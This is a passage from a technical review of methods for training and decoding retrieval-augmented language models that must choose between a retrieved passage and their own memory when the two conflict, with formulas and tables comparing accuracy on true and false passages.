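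The arithmetic is correct, but the limit on how much the model can change is an assumption. DPO discourages large changes without forbidding them, and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger ones. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, standard DPO on balanced pairs raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy with wrong hints from 62.5% to 80.7%, which also counts against a strong version of the argument.

Yan and colleagues' remedy, retrieval preference optimization (RPO), adds a third term inside the brackets of the DPO loss:

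$$\pm\frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D\mid q)}$$

Here $D$ is the retrieved text, $|D|$ is its length and $q$ is the question. The sign is positive if the preferred answer came from the passages and negative if it came from memory, so training makes helpful passages more probable given the question and misleading ones less probable. Dividing by the length stops the passages, which are far longer than the answers, from dominating the loss. The training is meant to teach the model to judge relevance while it answers, without a separate filter. However, the loss doesn't directly connect the probability the model gives a passage with whether it ignores that passage when answering. The two are linked only because they depend on the same weights.

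The choice of training examples may matter as much as the new term. Yan and colleagues ask the model each question with and without search results and keep the cases in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. In some of these cases, a passage containing the truth corrects the model's answer, and in others the passages mislead it. The correct answer is always the preferred one. The passages in the first group are real, so those examples need no invented facts.

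Llama-2-7B was trained on conflicts from Natural Questions and tested on four datasets. The last column covers PopQA questions for which all the retrieved information was wrong.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB | PopQA, wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 22.0% | 52.5% | 91.6% | 18.6% |
| Imitation | 51.3% | 36.0% | 54.3% | 94.6% | 19.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 53.6% | 43.5% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 19.3% |
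| Imitation, then RPO | 55.8% | 45.3% | 57.6% | 97.3% | 23.5% |

The extra term added 1.0 to 5.9 points to DPO with ordinary search results and 4.2 points with wrong passages, where DPO alone did no better than imitation. Yan and colleagues also scored the conflicts in PopQA separately and found that RPO clearly helped the model choose the right source, while imitation did not. These conflicts include correct passages that contradict a wrong memory, so the improvement with wrong passages apparently did not come from relying less on retrieved passages in general.

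### The four terms of TRACE

TRACE, the method from *Parameters vs. Context* (September 2026), also learns from wrong answers but does not use DPO. Leaving out the weights for individual examples, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{neg}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} + \lambda_{\text{comp}}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda_{\text{end}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\right)$$

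Each $\lambda$ sets the weight of a term.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is ordinary imitation. It is high when the words of the correct answer are improbable.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$, the unlikelihood term, averages $-\log(1-p)$ over the words of a wrong answer. A wrong word with a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs about 0.1.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ repeats the imitation term for the answer itself, with more weight on its later words.
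- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ penalizes the model for assigning probability to stopping before the answer is complete.

Separate terms raise the probability of the right answer and lower that of the wrong one, so the model can't do well by making both improbable, as it can with DPO. The last two terms address a side effect of training on conflicts, in which some models found the right answer but stopped too early, writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom". An exact-match test would count this as a failure to use the passage.

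The wrong answers come from a debate between models. The model in training answers a question with passages, a stronger model criticizes the answer, and a third model decides when to end the debate. It runs for at most five rounds and is not needed after training. Each example also has a label for whether memory, the passage or both support the correct answer. If neither does, TRACE discards the example.

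The table averages Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy over three kinds of ConFiQA question.

| Training and prompt | Correct passages | Wrong passages |
|---|---|---|
| None, question only | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| None, with passages | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| Imitation, with passages | 74.8% | 22.6% |
| TRACE, with passages | 89.6% | 41.4% |

TRACE reduced both errors. But choosing better between memory and the passage can't explain all of the gain, because the trained model did better with wrong passages than the original did from memory. It may have learned facts, improved its reasoning or got used to the required answer format. Some passages with a false step also contain true information that helps with a multi-step question. On single-fact questions, the gap was smaller (37.5% against 32.3%). The trained model's closed-book accuracy would help separate these explanations.

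Finishing the answer mattered, since the average over all six tests fell from 65.5% to 61.4% without the last two terms. Replacing the debate with the model's ordinary answers lowered it less, to 62.8%. No reported run removes only the unlikelihood term, so the contribution of the wrong answers is unknown.

TRACE also did worse when useful and distracting passages appeared together, as they do in ordinary search results. On HotPotQA, a set of multi-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.2% after TRACE and 33.6% after plain imitation.

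### What should the model answer when the passage is false?

These results are hard to compare because the methods define the right answer differently. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses another definition, close to that of an earlier DPO method, Divide-Then-Align. If the model's memory or the passages contain the true answer, *ERA* trains the model to prefer it. If neither does, the preferred answer is "I don't know", and the true answer is among the rejected ones because the model could reach it only by luck. If only the passages contain the true answer, the rejected answers include both the model's wrong answer from memory and "I don't know", so the pairs discourage unnecessary abstention as well as overcorrection.

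| Method | Correct passage, memory wrong | False passage, memory right | False passage, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowPO | The passage's answer | The passage's false answer | The passage's false answer |
| Context-DPO | Not in the training data | The passage's false answer | The passage's false answer |
| Balanced pairs (Sun and colleagues) | Not in the training data | The true answer | Not in the training data |
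| RPO | The passage's answer | The true answer | Left out |
| TRACE | The passage's answer | The true answer | Left out |
| ERA | The passage's answer | The true answer | "I don't know" |

Context-DPO and TRACE use the same benchmark in opposite ways. Context-DPO counts the answer "Charles III" as a failure, while TRACE would count it as a success. A model that always followed the passage would get a perfect adherence score in Context-DPO and close to zero on TRACE's tests with wrong passages.

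KnowPO and Context-DPO protect against overcorrection by teaching the model to follow false passages. This may be acceptable for a company that answers questions from its own checked manuals. RPO, TRACE and ERA teach the model to reject false claims, which risks overcorrection, and they rely on examples with correct passages to limit that risk. KnowPO's experiment with the ratio of pairs suggests that the number of such examples matters.

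Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule can be best for every collection of documents. If a share $p$ of the passages is correct, a method's overall accuracy is

$$p\,A_{\text{true}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{false}}$$

where the two $A$ terms are its accuracy with true and with false passages. Take an invented method that follows passages and scores 92% and 5%, and a more sceptical one that scores 80% and 50%. The first is better only if more than about 79% of the passages are correct.

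Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen existing methods on questions for which they had altered the supporting facts. No method did well both when the facts were right and when they were wrong. They then built a system that lets the user set the expected share of correct contexts. It estimates how reliable the model's own knowledge is and answers only if one candidate answer has a better than even chance of being right. When the setting matched the true share, the system scored at least as high as the best existing method at every mix of correct and incorrect contexts, and up to 26 points higher. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The system did no better than existing methods on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Outside a test, the developer has to estimate the share, which may be very different for a company's manuals and for the open web.

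## Can reinforcement learning teach a model when to use the passage?

Preference training usually learns from good and bad answers collected in advance, while reinforcement learning uses new answers that the model writes during training. Most recent work on retrieval uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. An answer's advantage compares its reward $R_i$ with the rewards $G$ of the whole group:

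$$A_i = z_G(R_i) = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model reads the report of Biden's withdrawal and answers "Harris" six times and "Biden" twice. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, each "Harris" has an advantage of 0.58 and each "Biden" has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight answers were "Harris", every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

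### What a correctness reward can distinguish

As in imitation training, a right answer counts the same whether the model recalls it from memory or reads it in the passage. A correctness reward can therefore favour one source only when the other is wrong, so how much the model learns to rely on each source depends on how often each is wrong in training.

Imitation keeps adjusting the model on questions it already answers correctly, while GRPO skips a question once every sampled answer in the group is right. GRPO might therefore cause less of the drift towards memory that Goyal and colleagues found in instruction tuning. Gupta and Gupta (2026) report consistent results in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on multi-step questions with clean passages and rewarded it for matching the words of the correct answer. Its score on such questions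 rose from 44.2 to 56.3.

They then gave the model false passages about facts it had memorized. Among answers that matched either the passage or memory, the share that followed the passage started at 55.8% and rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points across four training runs. The reward made the model better at the task without noticeably changing how often it followed the passage over its memory.

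*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple right-or-wrong reward can also strengthen a model's memory. This makes it harder to tell whether training improved the model's reading of the passage or its memory.

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train models to say "I don't know" when a passage was insufficient. In their benchmark, a correct answer counts as leakage from memory if the passage lacks the key information. This test detects recall when the evidence is missing, but it can't show which source the model used when the passage contained the answer.

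### The model has to try the right answer

GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this limit in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a text game whose ideal strategy they knew exactly. A key usually opens a chest, but it sometimes jams. In a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the player has to decide how many failures justify giving up on the key.

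They trained small models from scratch on games played by a scripted player whose chance of switching tools matched the probability that the lock had changed. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the key is still the better choice after one failure, but the hammer is better after two. The models put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning moved these figures to 10% and 77%, making the models more likely to choose the better tool in both cases.

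But when at most one in 232 decisions in the training games was a timely switch, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and the already small probability of using the hammer fell by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch. Whether a run learned depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning, though that number is specific to this game and training recipe.

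If the same holds for retrieval, a correctness reward could make a model that almost never accepts corrections even less likely to accept one, because answering from memory usually earns the reward. A model that accepts a correction 2% of the time will do so at least once in only 15% of groups of eight attempts. Ordinary models have the opposite problem, since they usually follow the passage and seldom try answering from memory when it is false.

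### Sampling with and without the passage

Knowledgeable-R1, a method from *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), supplies those missing attempts. For each question, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers with the passage and 16 without it.
2. The software places the answers written without the passage after the prompt that contains it, and computes how probable the model finds them there. These carried-over answers show what the model would say if it ignored the passage.
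3. Every answer earns a reward for being correct, and the software computes its advantage.
4. Training adjusts the model on all three kinds of answer.

Let $M$ be the rewards of the answers written without the passage, $P$ the rewards of those written with it, and $U$ both sets together. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{without}} = z_M(R), \qquad A_{\text{with}} = z_P(R) + z_U(R), \qquad A_{\text{carried}} = z_U(R)$$

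Comparisons within $M$ or $P$ are "local", and those within $U$ are "global". The global comparison shows whether the model did better on this question by reading the passage or by remembering.

The method then treats successes and failures of memory differently. It leaves positive advantages of carried-over answers alone but multiplies negative ones by a coefficient $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1:

$$\beta = \text{clip}\left(\frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{+}}{S_{-}},\ 0.01,\ 1\right)$$

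Here $S_{\text{with}}$ is the total advantage of the answers written with the passage, and $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the totals of the positive and negative advantages of the carried-over answers. Since $S_-$ is negative, $\beta$ falls to 0.01 whenever $S_{\text{with}}$ exceeds $S_+$. The penalty for answering from memory therefore almost disappears when the passages are clearly the better source.

In an invented example, the model remembers Biden, and the passage correctly names Harris. Of its four answers with the passage, three are "Harris" and one is "Mark Kelly". All four answers without it are "Biden". Each "Harris" has an advantage of 0.58 + 1.29 = 1.87. Each carried-over "Biden" has an advantage of −0.77, which shrinks to −0.008 if $\beta$ is 0.01. In a second example, a newer model remembers Harris, and the passage falsely names Buttigieg. If every answer with the passage is "Buttigieg"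 and every answer without it is "Harris", each carried-over "Harris" keeps its full advantage of 1.

Correct answers from memory thus get the full reward, while wrong ones get as little as 1% of the usual penalty. Training never rewards a wrong answer, because its advantage can't be positive. But it rewards the model for overriding false passages and barely penalizes it for overriding true ones, so the model could learn to override passages in general.

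The paper calls this danger "overcorrection" and gives the example of a country that has changed its capital. It guards against this with the extra local term for answers written with the passage. In the main experiments, half of the passages about altered facts were false, and in one run $\beta$ fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps.

### Did accuracy on correct passages fall?

The tests cover five conditions. The first three use questions from ConFiQA with correct passages, false passages, or both. The fourth uses a Chinese pharmacists' examination with irrelevant documents, and the fifth uses three sets of multi-step questions whose passages are only partly relevant. The table shows the average accuracy for each condition. "GRPO" means ordinary GRPO, in which the model always sees the passage.

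| Passages | Qwen2.5-7B: prompt only | Qwen2.5-7B: GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B: Knowledgeable-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B: prompt only | Llama-3.1-8B: GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B: Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68.8% | 78.3% | 77.2% | 67.8% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| False | 10.9% | 24.2% | 36.9% | 21.4% | 38.8% | 47.0% |
| Correct and false | 59.5% | 75.3% | 76.3% | 61.2% | 76.6% | 73.7% |
| Irrelevant | 62.2% | 66.5% | 67.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% | 49.6% |
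| Partly relevant | 16.4% | 24.6% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 30.9% | 32.4% |

Ordinary GRPO already improved accuracy with both correct and false passages. Knowledgeable-R1 did much better than GRPO with false passages, but slightly worse with correct ones. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports a 23% gain in counterfactual scenarios "without degradation when the retrieved context is fully accurate". The claim of no degradation holds relative to prompting alone. Relative to ordinary GRPO, Knowledgeable-R1 scored lower in 9 of 12 comparisons with correct passages, across four models and three kinds of question. The average loss was 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-14B, 1.2 for the 7B model, 2.1 for Llama and 5.7 for Qwen2.5-3B.

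The 23% figure is an average gain over GRPO, in percentage points, and covers only questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without a passage. On all questions with false passages, the model's gain was 12.7 points. For Llama, the gains were about 10 points on questions it could answer without a passage and 8 on the full set.

Lower accuracy with correct passages matters more here than in many other tests, because Qwen2.5-7B answered only 28% of these questions correctly from memory. Most of the correct passages therefore supplied an answer the model had got wrong. The next table shows the paper's separate results for these cases, both for multi-step questions whose passages concern several altered facts and for single-fact questions. In the middle row, $\beta$ stays fixed during training.

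| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Multi-step: only the passage right | Multi-step: only memory right | Single-fact: only the passage right | Single-fact: only memory right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.2% | 46.5% | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, fixed $\beta$ | 72.6% | 52.2% | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, adaptive $\beta$ | 69.1% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 66.0% |

Adapting $\beta$ raised accuracy by 27 and 13 points when only memory was right, and lowered it by 3.6 and 1.5 points when only the passage was right. Overcorrection would produce this pattern, but the drop could also be chance, since the percentages imply about 840 questions in which only the passage was right, and the two versions differ by 22 correct answers. The scores also don't show how many of the errors repeated the model's old answer. The safeguard seems to help, since removing the local term for answers written with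 the passage lowered accuracy by a further 2.2 and 4.3 points when only the passage was right.

Developers can adjust the trade-off. Doubling the weight on answers written with the passage raised accuracy on the multi-step questions with several altered facts from 75.5% to 78.0% when the passages were correct, and lowered it from 37.3% to 32.7% when they were false. Ordinary GRPO scored 77.4% with correct passages and 19.7% with false ones. Most of the improvement over GRPO on false passages was therefore possible without any loss of accuracy on correct ones.

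Another experiment varied the share of false passages in training. It used multi-step questions with one altered fact.

| False passages in training | GRPO: correct passage | GRPO: false passage | Knowledgeable-R1: correct passage | Knowledgeable-R1: false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6% | 14.3% | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 74.9% | 20.0% | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 26.9% | 75.1% | 43.9% |

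Accuracy with correct passages rose with both methods as the share of false passages in training increased down the table. It should have fallen if false passages had taught the models to distrust passages in general. One possible reason for the rise is that the models already answered many questions reliably when given correct passages, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all right. A training set with more false passages may therefore have given the models more to learn from.

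Training with half of the passages false also improved the models' accuracy without any passage. On the questions used for the correct-passage test, this accuracy rose from 27.7% to 32.5% with GRPO and to 35.6% with Knowledgeable-R1. Some of the improvement with false passages may therefore come from better recall or from practice with the answer format.

This is some of the best evidence that training on false passages does not have to cause overcorrection. However, a wrong answer to a multi-step question is often a guess, so these tests provide little information about cases where a model firmly remembers an outdated fact.

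### Rewarding answers that depend on the passage

A developer can also reward the model directly for relying on evidence. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, compare how probable an answer is with all the documents in the prompt and with one supporting document removed:

$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log P(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log P(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

Here $y$ is the whole response, $q$ is the question, $D$ is the set of documents and $D^+$ contains the ones labelled as supporting the answer. The minimum picks the document whose removal hurts most. The contrastive likelihood reward is

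$$R_{\text{CLR}}(y) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T} & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(y) > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. Without the division by $\sqrt{T}$, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses. Tan and colleagues chose the threshold of 1 because more than 95% of the responses below it contained nothing recognizable from the supporting documents.

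In an invented example, two 16-token responses are both correct, so a correctness reward would treat them alike. Both have a log-probability of −3 when all documents are present. Removing the most important document lowers the first response's log-probability to −11, so $\mathcal{E}$ is 8 and the reward is 8/4 = 2. The second response comes from memory, and its log-probability falls only to −3.6, so $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.6 and the reward is zero.

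This should help most when a correct passage contradicts memory. A model that remembers Biden gives "Harris" a low probability until it sees the passage, so it receives a large reward for taking the answer from the passage. A model that already knows about Harris receives little reward for the same answer.

The contrastive reward alone would also favour an answer that is faithful to a false document. Tan and colleagues therefore tried a combined version, which rescales the contrastive reward to between 0 and 1 within each group and multiplies it by 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The correct answer that depends least on the documents can then earn 0, the same as a wrong answer.

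They trained two Qwen3 models, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests. The figures in brackets are for one of those tests, PRGB, which uses placeholders to keep the model's own knowledge from helping.

| Model | Correctness reward | Contrastive reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 83.6 (86.7) | 83.8 (88.1) | 85.0 (89.4) |
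| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 77.0 (76.6) | 79.7 (76.6) | 80.4 (77.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 83.1 (85.9) | 85.0 (89.5) | 84.9 (88.9) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 80.0 (76.7) | 82.3 (78.7) | 83.1 (79.3) |

The combined reward beat the correctness reward by 1.4 to 3.4 points on average. On PRGB, the contrastive reward's lead over the correctness reward ranges from 0 to 3.6 points, although Tan and colleagues describe its lead as more than 3 points in every comparison. During training, the benefit from documents grew while accuracy without them stayed about the same, so the model did not seem to lose knowledge.

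None of these tests separates passages that contradict the model's memory from those that don't. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward doesn't handle false documents when memory is right, and that it may penalize a correct answer for contradicting a false document. Gupta and Gupta tested a similar reward on conflicts between passage and memory, comparing the answer's probability with and without the whole passage. In a single run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of decisive answers that followed the passage rose by only 1.8 points. Their model was much smaller than those of Tan and colleagues, so the reward might work better in a larger one, but high scores on ordinary questions can't show whether it does.

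### Rewarding the passage's answer even when it is false

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduce CANOE, which trains a model to give the passage's answer whether or not it is true. They built 10,000 questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write the passages. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, some come mixed with passages about other facts, and some are counterfactual. On counterfactual passages, the model earns no reward for the answer it remembers, so the reward distinguishes reading the passage from recalling a fact.

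In CANOE, the model writes a long answer and then a short one. The short answer earns a reward if it matches the target exactly. To score the long answer, CANOE puts it in the prompt in place of the passage and checks whether the model can still work out the target. CANOE also rewards the right format. A model trained using standard GRPO with a reward for short answers alone tended to copy fragments of the passage when asked for full responses. Its long answers were rated 23.5 for quality, compared with 79.7 for CANOE.

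The table shows how often Llama-3-8B's response contained the expected answer. For the counterfactual passages, the expected answer is the false one.

| Training | Counterfactual passages | True passages | Ordinary search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 59.3% | 44.8% |
| Imitation on CANOE's data | 70.3% | 59.9% | 21.0% |
| Context-DPO | 72.9% | 59.5% | 43.8% |
| CANOE | 80.9% | 84.9% | 51.7% |

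Imitation and Context-DPO taught the model to follow counterfactual passages without improving its use of true ones. CANOE improved both, and did better with search results, which are often noisy and sometimes lack the answer. When tested without passages, the model showed no loss of factual knowledge. Si and colleagues did not test whether it could resist a false passage when its memory was right. The rise from 58.2% to 80.9% suggests that it would resist less often, because every answer counted as correct in that column is false.

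Gupta and Gupta found almost no benefit from a similar reward. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for giving the false answer in its passage, the share of decisive answers that followed new false passages rose by 0.8 points. They suspected that the model wrote the passage's answer too rarely during training for the reward to have much effect. This would resemble the game-playing models, which seldom tried the hammer. But a further experiment counted against this explanation. Imitation training made the passage's answer more common among the model's attempts, yet the same GRPO recipe, with its reward for correct answers, then added only 0.1 points.

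Training by imitation and training on preference pairs did shift the same model towards the passage, by about 6 and 9 points on average. In both cases, at least seven of the eight attention heads that most influenced the choice between passage and memory were the same as before training. The small model therefore already had most of the mechanism it needed to follow passages, but GRPO did not strengthen that mechanism. CANOE used larger models, more varied passages and a different reward, and no experiment has yet shown which of these explains its different result.

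## What is lost when a model is trained to trust passages more?

Training a model to follow its passages more closely should keep it from ignoring correct ones. But the model may also follow more false passages, and it may answer less accurately when it has no passage.

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) measured both losses. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each training question came with eight one-sentence documents written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Either none, four or all eight supported the correct answer, and the rest came from a different subject. This varied the amount of useful evidence while keeping the prompts about the same length.

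They then tested the models on new questions with eight supporting sentences, no sentences, or eight sentences that pointed to a particular wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

| Training | 0.6B: supporting | 0.6B: none | 0.6B: misleading | 14B: supporting | 14B: none | 14B: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.7% | 23.4% | 15.3% | 85.4% | 63.5% | 36.9% |
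| Questions only | 49.7% | 32.3% | 26.9% | 86.6% | 64.1% | 43.4% |
| Eight irrelevant sentences | 47.7% | 28.6% | 25.6% | 86.3% | 64.7% | 43.0% |
| Four relevant, four irrelevant | 72.9% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 89.8% | 62.3% | 30.2% |
| Eight relevant sentences | 73.8% | 23.2% | 8.9% | 89.8% | 58.4% | 28.5% |

Replacing the irrelevant training sentences with relevant ones raised the 14B model's score by 3.5 points with supporting evidence, but lowered it by 6.3 points without evidence and by 14.5 points with misleading evidence. All five models changed in the same directions, although the 8B model's 1.7-point drop without evidence could be chance. The relevant training sentences always supported the right answer, so by the $n + m$ rule, following them was the best policy in training, and the models then applied that policy to misleading sentences.

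When tested without evidence, the 14B model scored 5 points lower after training on relevant sentences than before any training, which is a real loss of knowledge. The 0.6B model's score stayed about the same, so it looks worse only in comparison with the other training runs, which raised the score.

These results also bear on overcorrection, because training on irrelevant sentences with true answers as the targets is a simple form of noise-robustness training. It lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy with supporting evidence from 60.7% to 47.7%, the 1.7B model's by 5.4 points, and the larger models' by at most 1.5 points. But training on questions alone lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy nearly as much, so the irrelevant sentences were probably not the main cause. These averages don't separate out conflicts.

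Another experiment compared training only a model's attention weights with training only its feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored facts. Goyal and colleagues had tried attention-only training as a remedy for falling context adherence. In this comparison, attention-only training left the 4B model 2.2 points more accurate with supporting evidence than feed-forward-only training did, but 2.9 points less accurate without evidence and 12.0 points less accurate with misleading evidence.

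Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that a model with more context may need to store less. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the expected error at or below $\rho$ when the model sees $k$ tokens of context. Then

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho) \quad \text{for } m > k$$

because a model that sees $m$ tokens can always ignore the extra ones. The proof shows that the weights could store less, not that training will make them do so.

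Pushing a model to favour the passage can also make it misread the passage. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the mistakes that models made when passages contradicted their memory. On the multi-step questions in MuSiQue, 13.6% of ordinary answers wrongly kept to memory and 5.2% misread the passage. A decoding method that favours the passage changed these figures to 7.3% and 14.3%, so the total rose from 18.8% to 21.6%. A prompt that favours the passage did better, at 9% and 6.4%. The paper calls the increase in misreadings "overcorrection", which is the opposite of rejecting a correct passage.

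### Recovering the remembered answer

A model that repeats a false passage may still be able to answer correctly without it. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B on NQ-Swap, a benchmark built by entity substitution. The model answered 91.5% of the questions correctly without a passage and 42.0% with a misleading one, even though the prompt warned that the context might be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer.

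Their method, intent-guided decoding, raised accuracy to 77.0% without any training. It compares the model's word probabilities under several prompts:

- $p_{\text{user}}$ comes from the user's ordinary prompt, with the passage.
- $p_{\text{ctx}}$ comes from a prompt that tells the model to follow a relevant snippet of the passage.
- $p_{\text{mem}}$ is an average over three differently worded prompts without the passage.

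The software first looks for clear cases. It outputs the remembered answer directly if the three closed-book prompts largely agree on it and make it at least three times as probable as the passage's answer, after adjusting for length. The ordinary prompt must also make it at least as probable as the passage's answer. In all other cases, the software adjusts the probability of each next word $v$:

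$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{p_{\text{mem}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\lambda$ favours the passage and a negative one favours memory. In an invented example, the model gives "Taiwan" a probability of 0.6 and "Germany" 0.4 under the ordinary prompt. These become 0.9 and 0.1 under the passage prompt, and 0.1 and 0.9 under the closed-book prompts. The final probability of "Germany" is 0.86 with $\lambda = -0.5$ and 0.07 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

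The size of $\lambda$ grows with the disagreement between the passage and memory prompts. Its sign depends on which prompt gives more confident predictions and on what the user asked for. The calculation starts from 90% trust in the passage in "strict" mode, which is for users who want answers from the document, and from 30% in "truth" mode.

The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in truth mode. The passages are correct in the first three datasets and misleading in the last three.

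| Method | KILT-NQ | TriviaQA | SQuAD | ConflictBank | NQ-Swap | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 37.2% | 65.6% | 31.2% | 61.2% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Passage, ordinary decoding | 74.2% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| Passage, intent-guided decoding | 70.8% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 55.4% | 77.0% | 89.4% |

The method lowered accuracy for all five models on all three datasets with correct passages, by 0.6 to 7.2 points. A stronger adjustment generally recovered more remembered answers but lost more correct answers from passages.

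In strict mode, the same method raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B followed NQ-Swap's altered passages from 63.0% to 81.0%. One model can therefore serve users with different needs. But the software has to compute five sets of probabilities for every word, and someone has to choose the mode.

### Should a relevant passage always win?

Li and colleagues rank every relevant passage above the model's memory. The case for this rule is that the operator chose the documents and needs a dependable way to update the model. The operator can trace a wrong answer to a document and correct the document, but a wrong memory is much harder to find and fix. If the model overrides documents whenever its confidence in its own answer is high, updates will fail most often for the facts it learned best.

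Huang and colleagues argue instead that trust should depend on the evidence for the passage and on the model's confidence in its own knowledge. Knowledgeable-R1 fits this view, since it rewards correct answers from memory when passages are false. An operator who connects a model to web search has not really chosen the pages it retrieves. Wu and colleagues mention headlines about Google's AI summaries recommending that people eat rocks or put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned erroneous or satirical pages.

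Real mistakes by people can mislead models as much as synthetic ones. Huang and colleagues collected Reddit posts that contain factual errors and wrote questions about them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered 80.7% of these questions correctly from memory, but only 12.5% with the erroneous post in its prompt. A prompt that warned that the context might be wrong and told the model to use its own judgement raised this to 79.0%. This prompt required no training, and it lowered accuracy with correct contexts only from 96.0% to 91.5%.

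The dispute is largely about whether a model's confidence can separate a false passage from a correct update. Models already use confidence to some extent. In *ClashEval*, when the probability of a model's own answer was 10 points higher, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues also tested a rule that ranks the probability of each closed-book answer among all closed-book answers, ranks the probability of each answer given with a document among all such answers, and chooses whichever answer ranks higher.

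The rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where only one source was right. But it improved one side at the expense of the other:

| Error | GPT-4o: before | GPT-4o: after | Llama-3: before | Llama-3: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the document's answer when only memory is right | 61% | 21% | 53% | 22% |
| Keeps its own answer when only the document is right | 4% | 17% | 4% | 38% |

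The percentages after correction are double those in the paper because the paper pools the two kinds of case in equal shares. The second row shows the error that overcorrection would produce, although no training caused it here.

For facts that don't change, high confidence is a good sign that a model's answer is right. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked five models the same questions 32 times each. They counted a model as reliably knowing a fact if at least 85% of its repeated answers were correct. When a model's confidence in an answer was at least 0.9, there was at least an 88% chance that it reliably knew the fact. High confidence doesn't help with facts that have changed since the model was trained.

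Huang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to reason about conflicts between sources before answering. For each training pair, the model wrote one explanation arguing for the correct source and another arguing for the wrong source, after the researchers told it that source was correct. Direct preference optimization then taught the model to prefer the first explanation.

On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 12.0% under ordinary prompting to 61.0% with false contexts, but fell from 96.0% to 85.3% with correct ones. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 29.3% with false contexts and fell from 91.3% to 70.0% with correct ones. This drop more likely came from weighing the context against an old or weak memory than from the training itself, because the untrained model scored 66.0% when it reasoned in a similar way.

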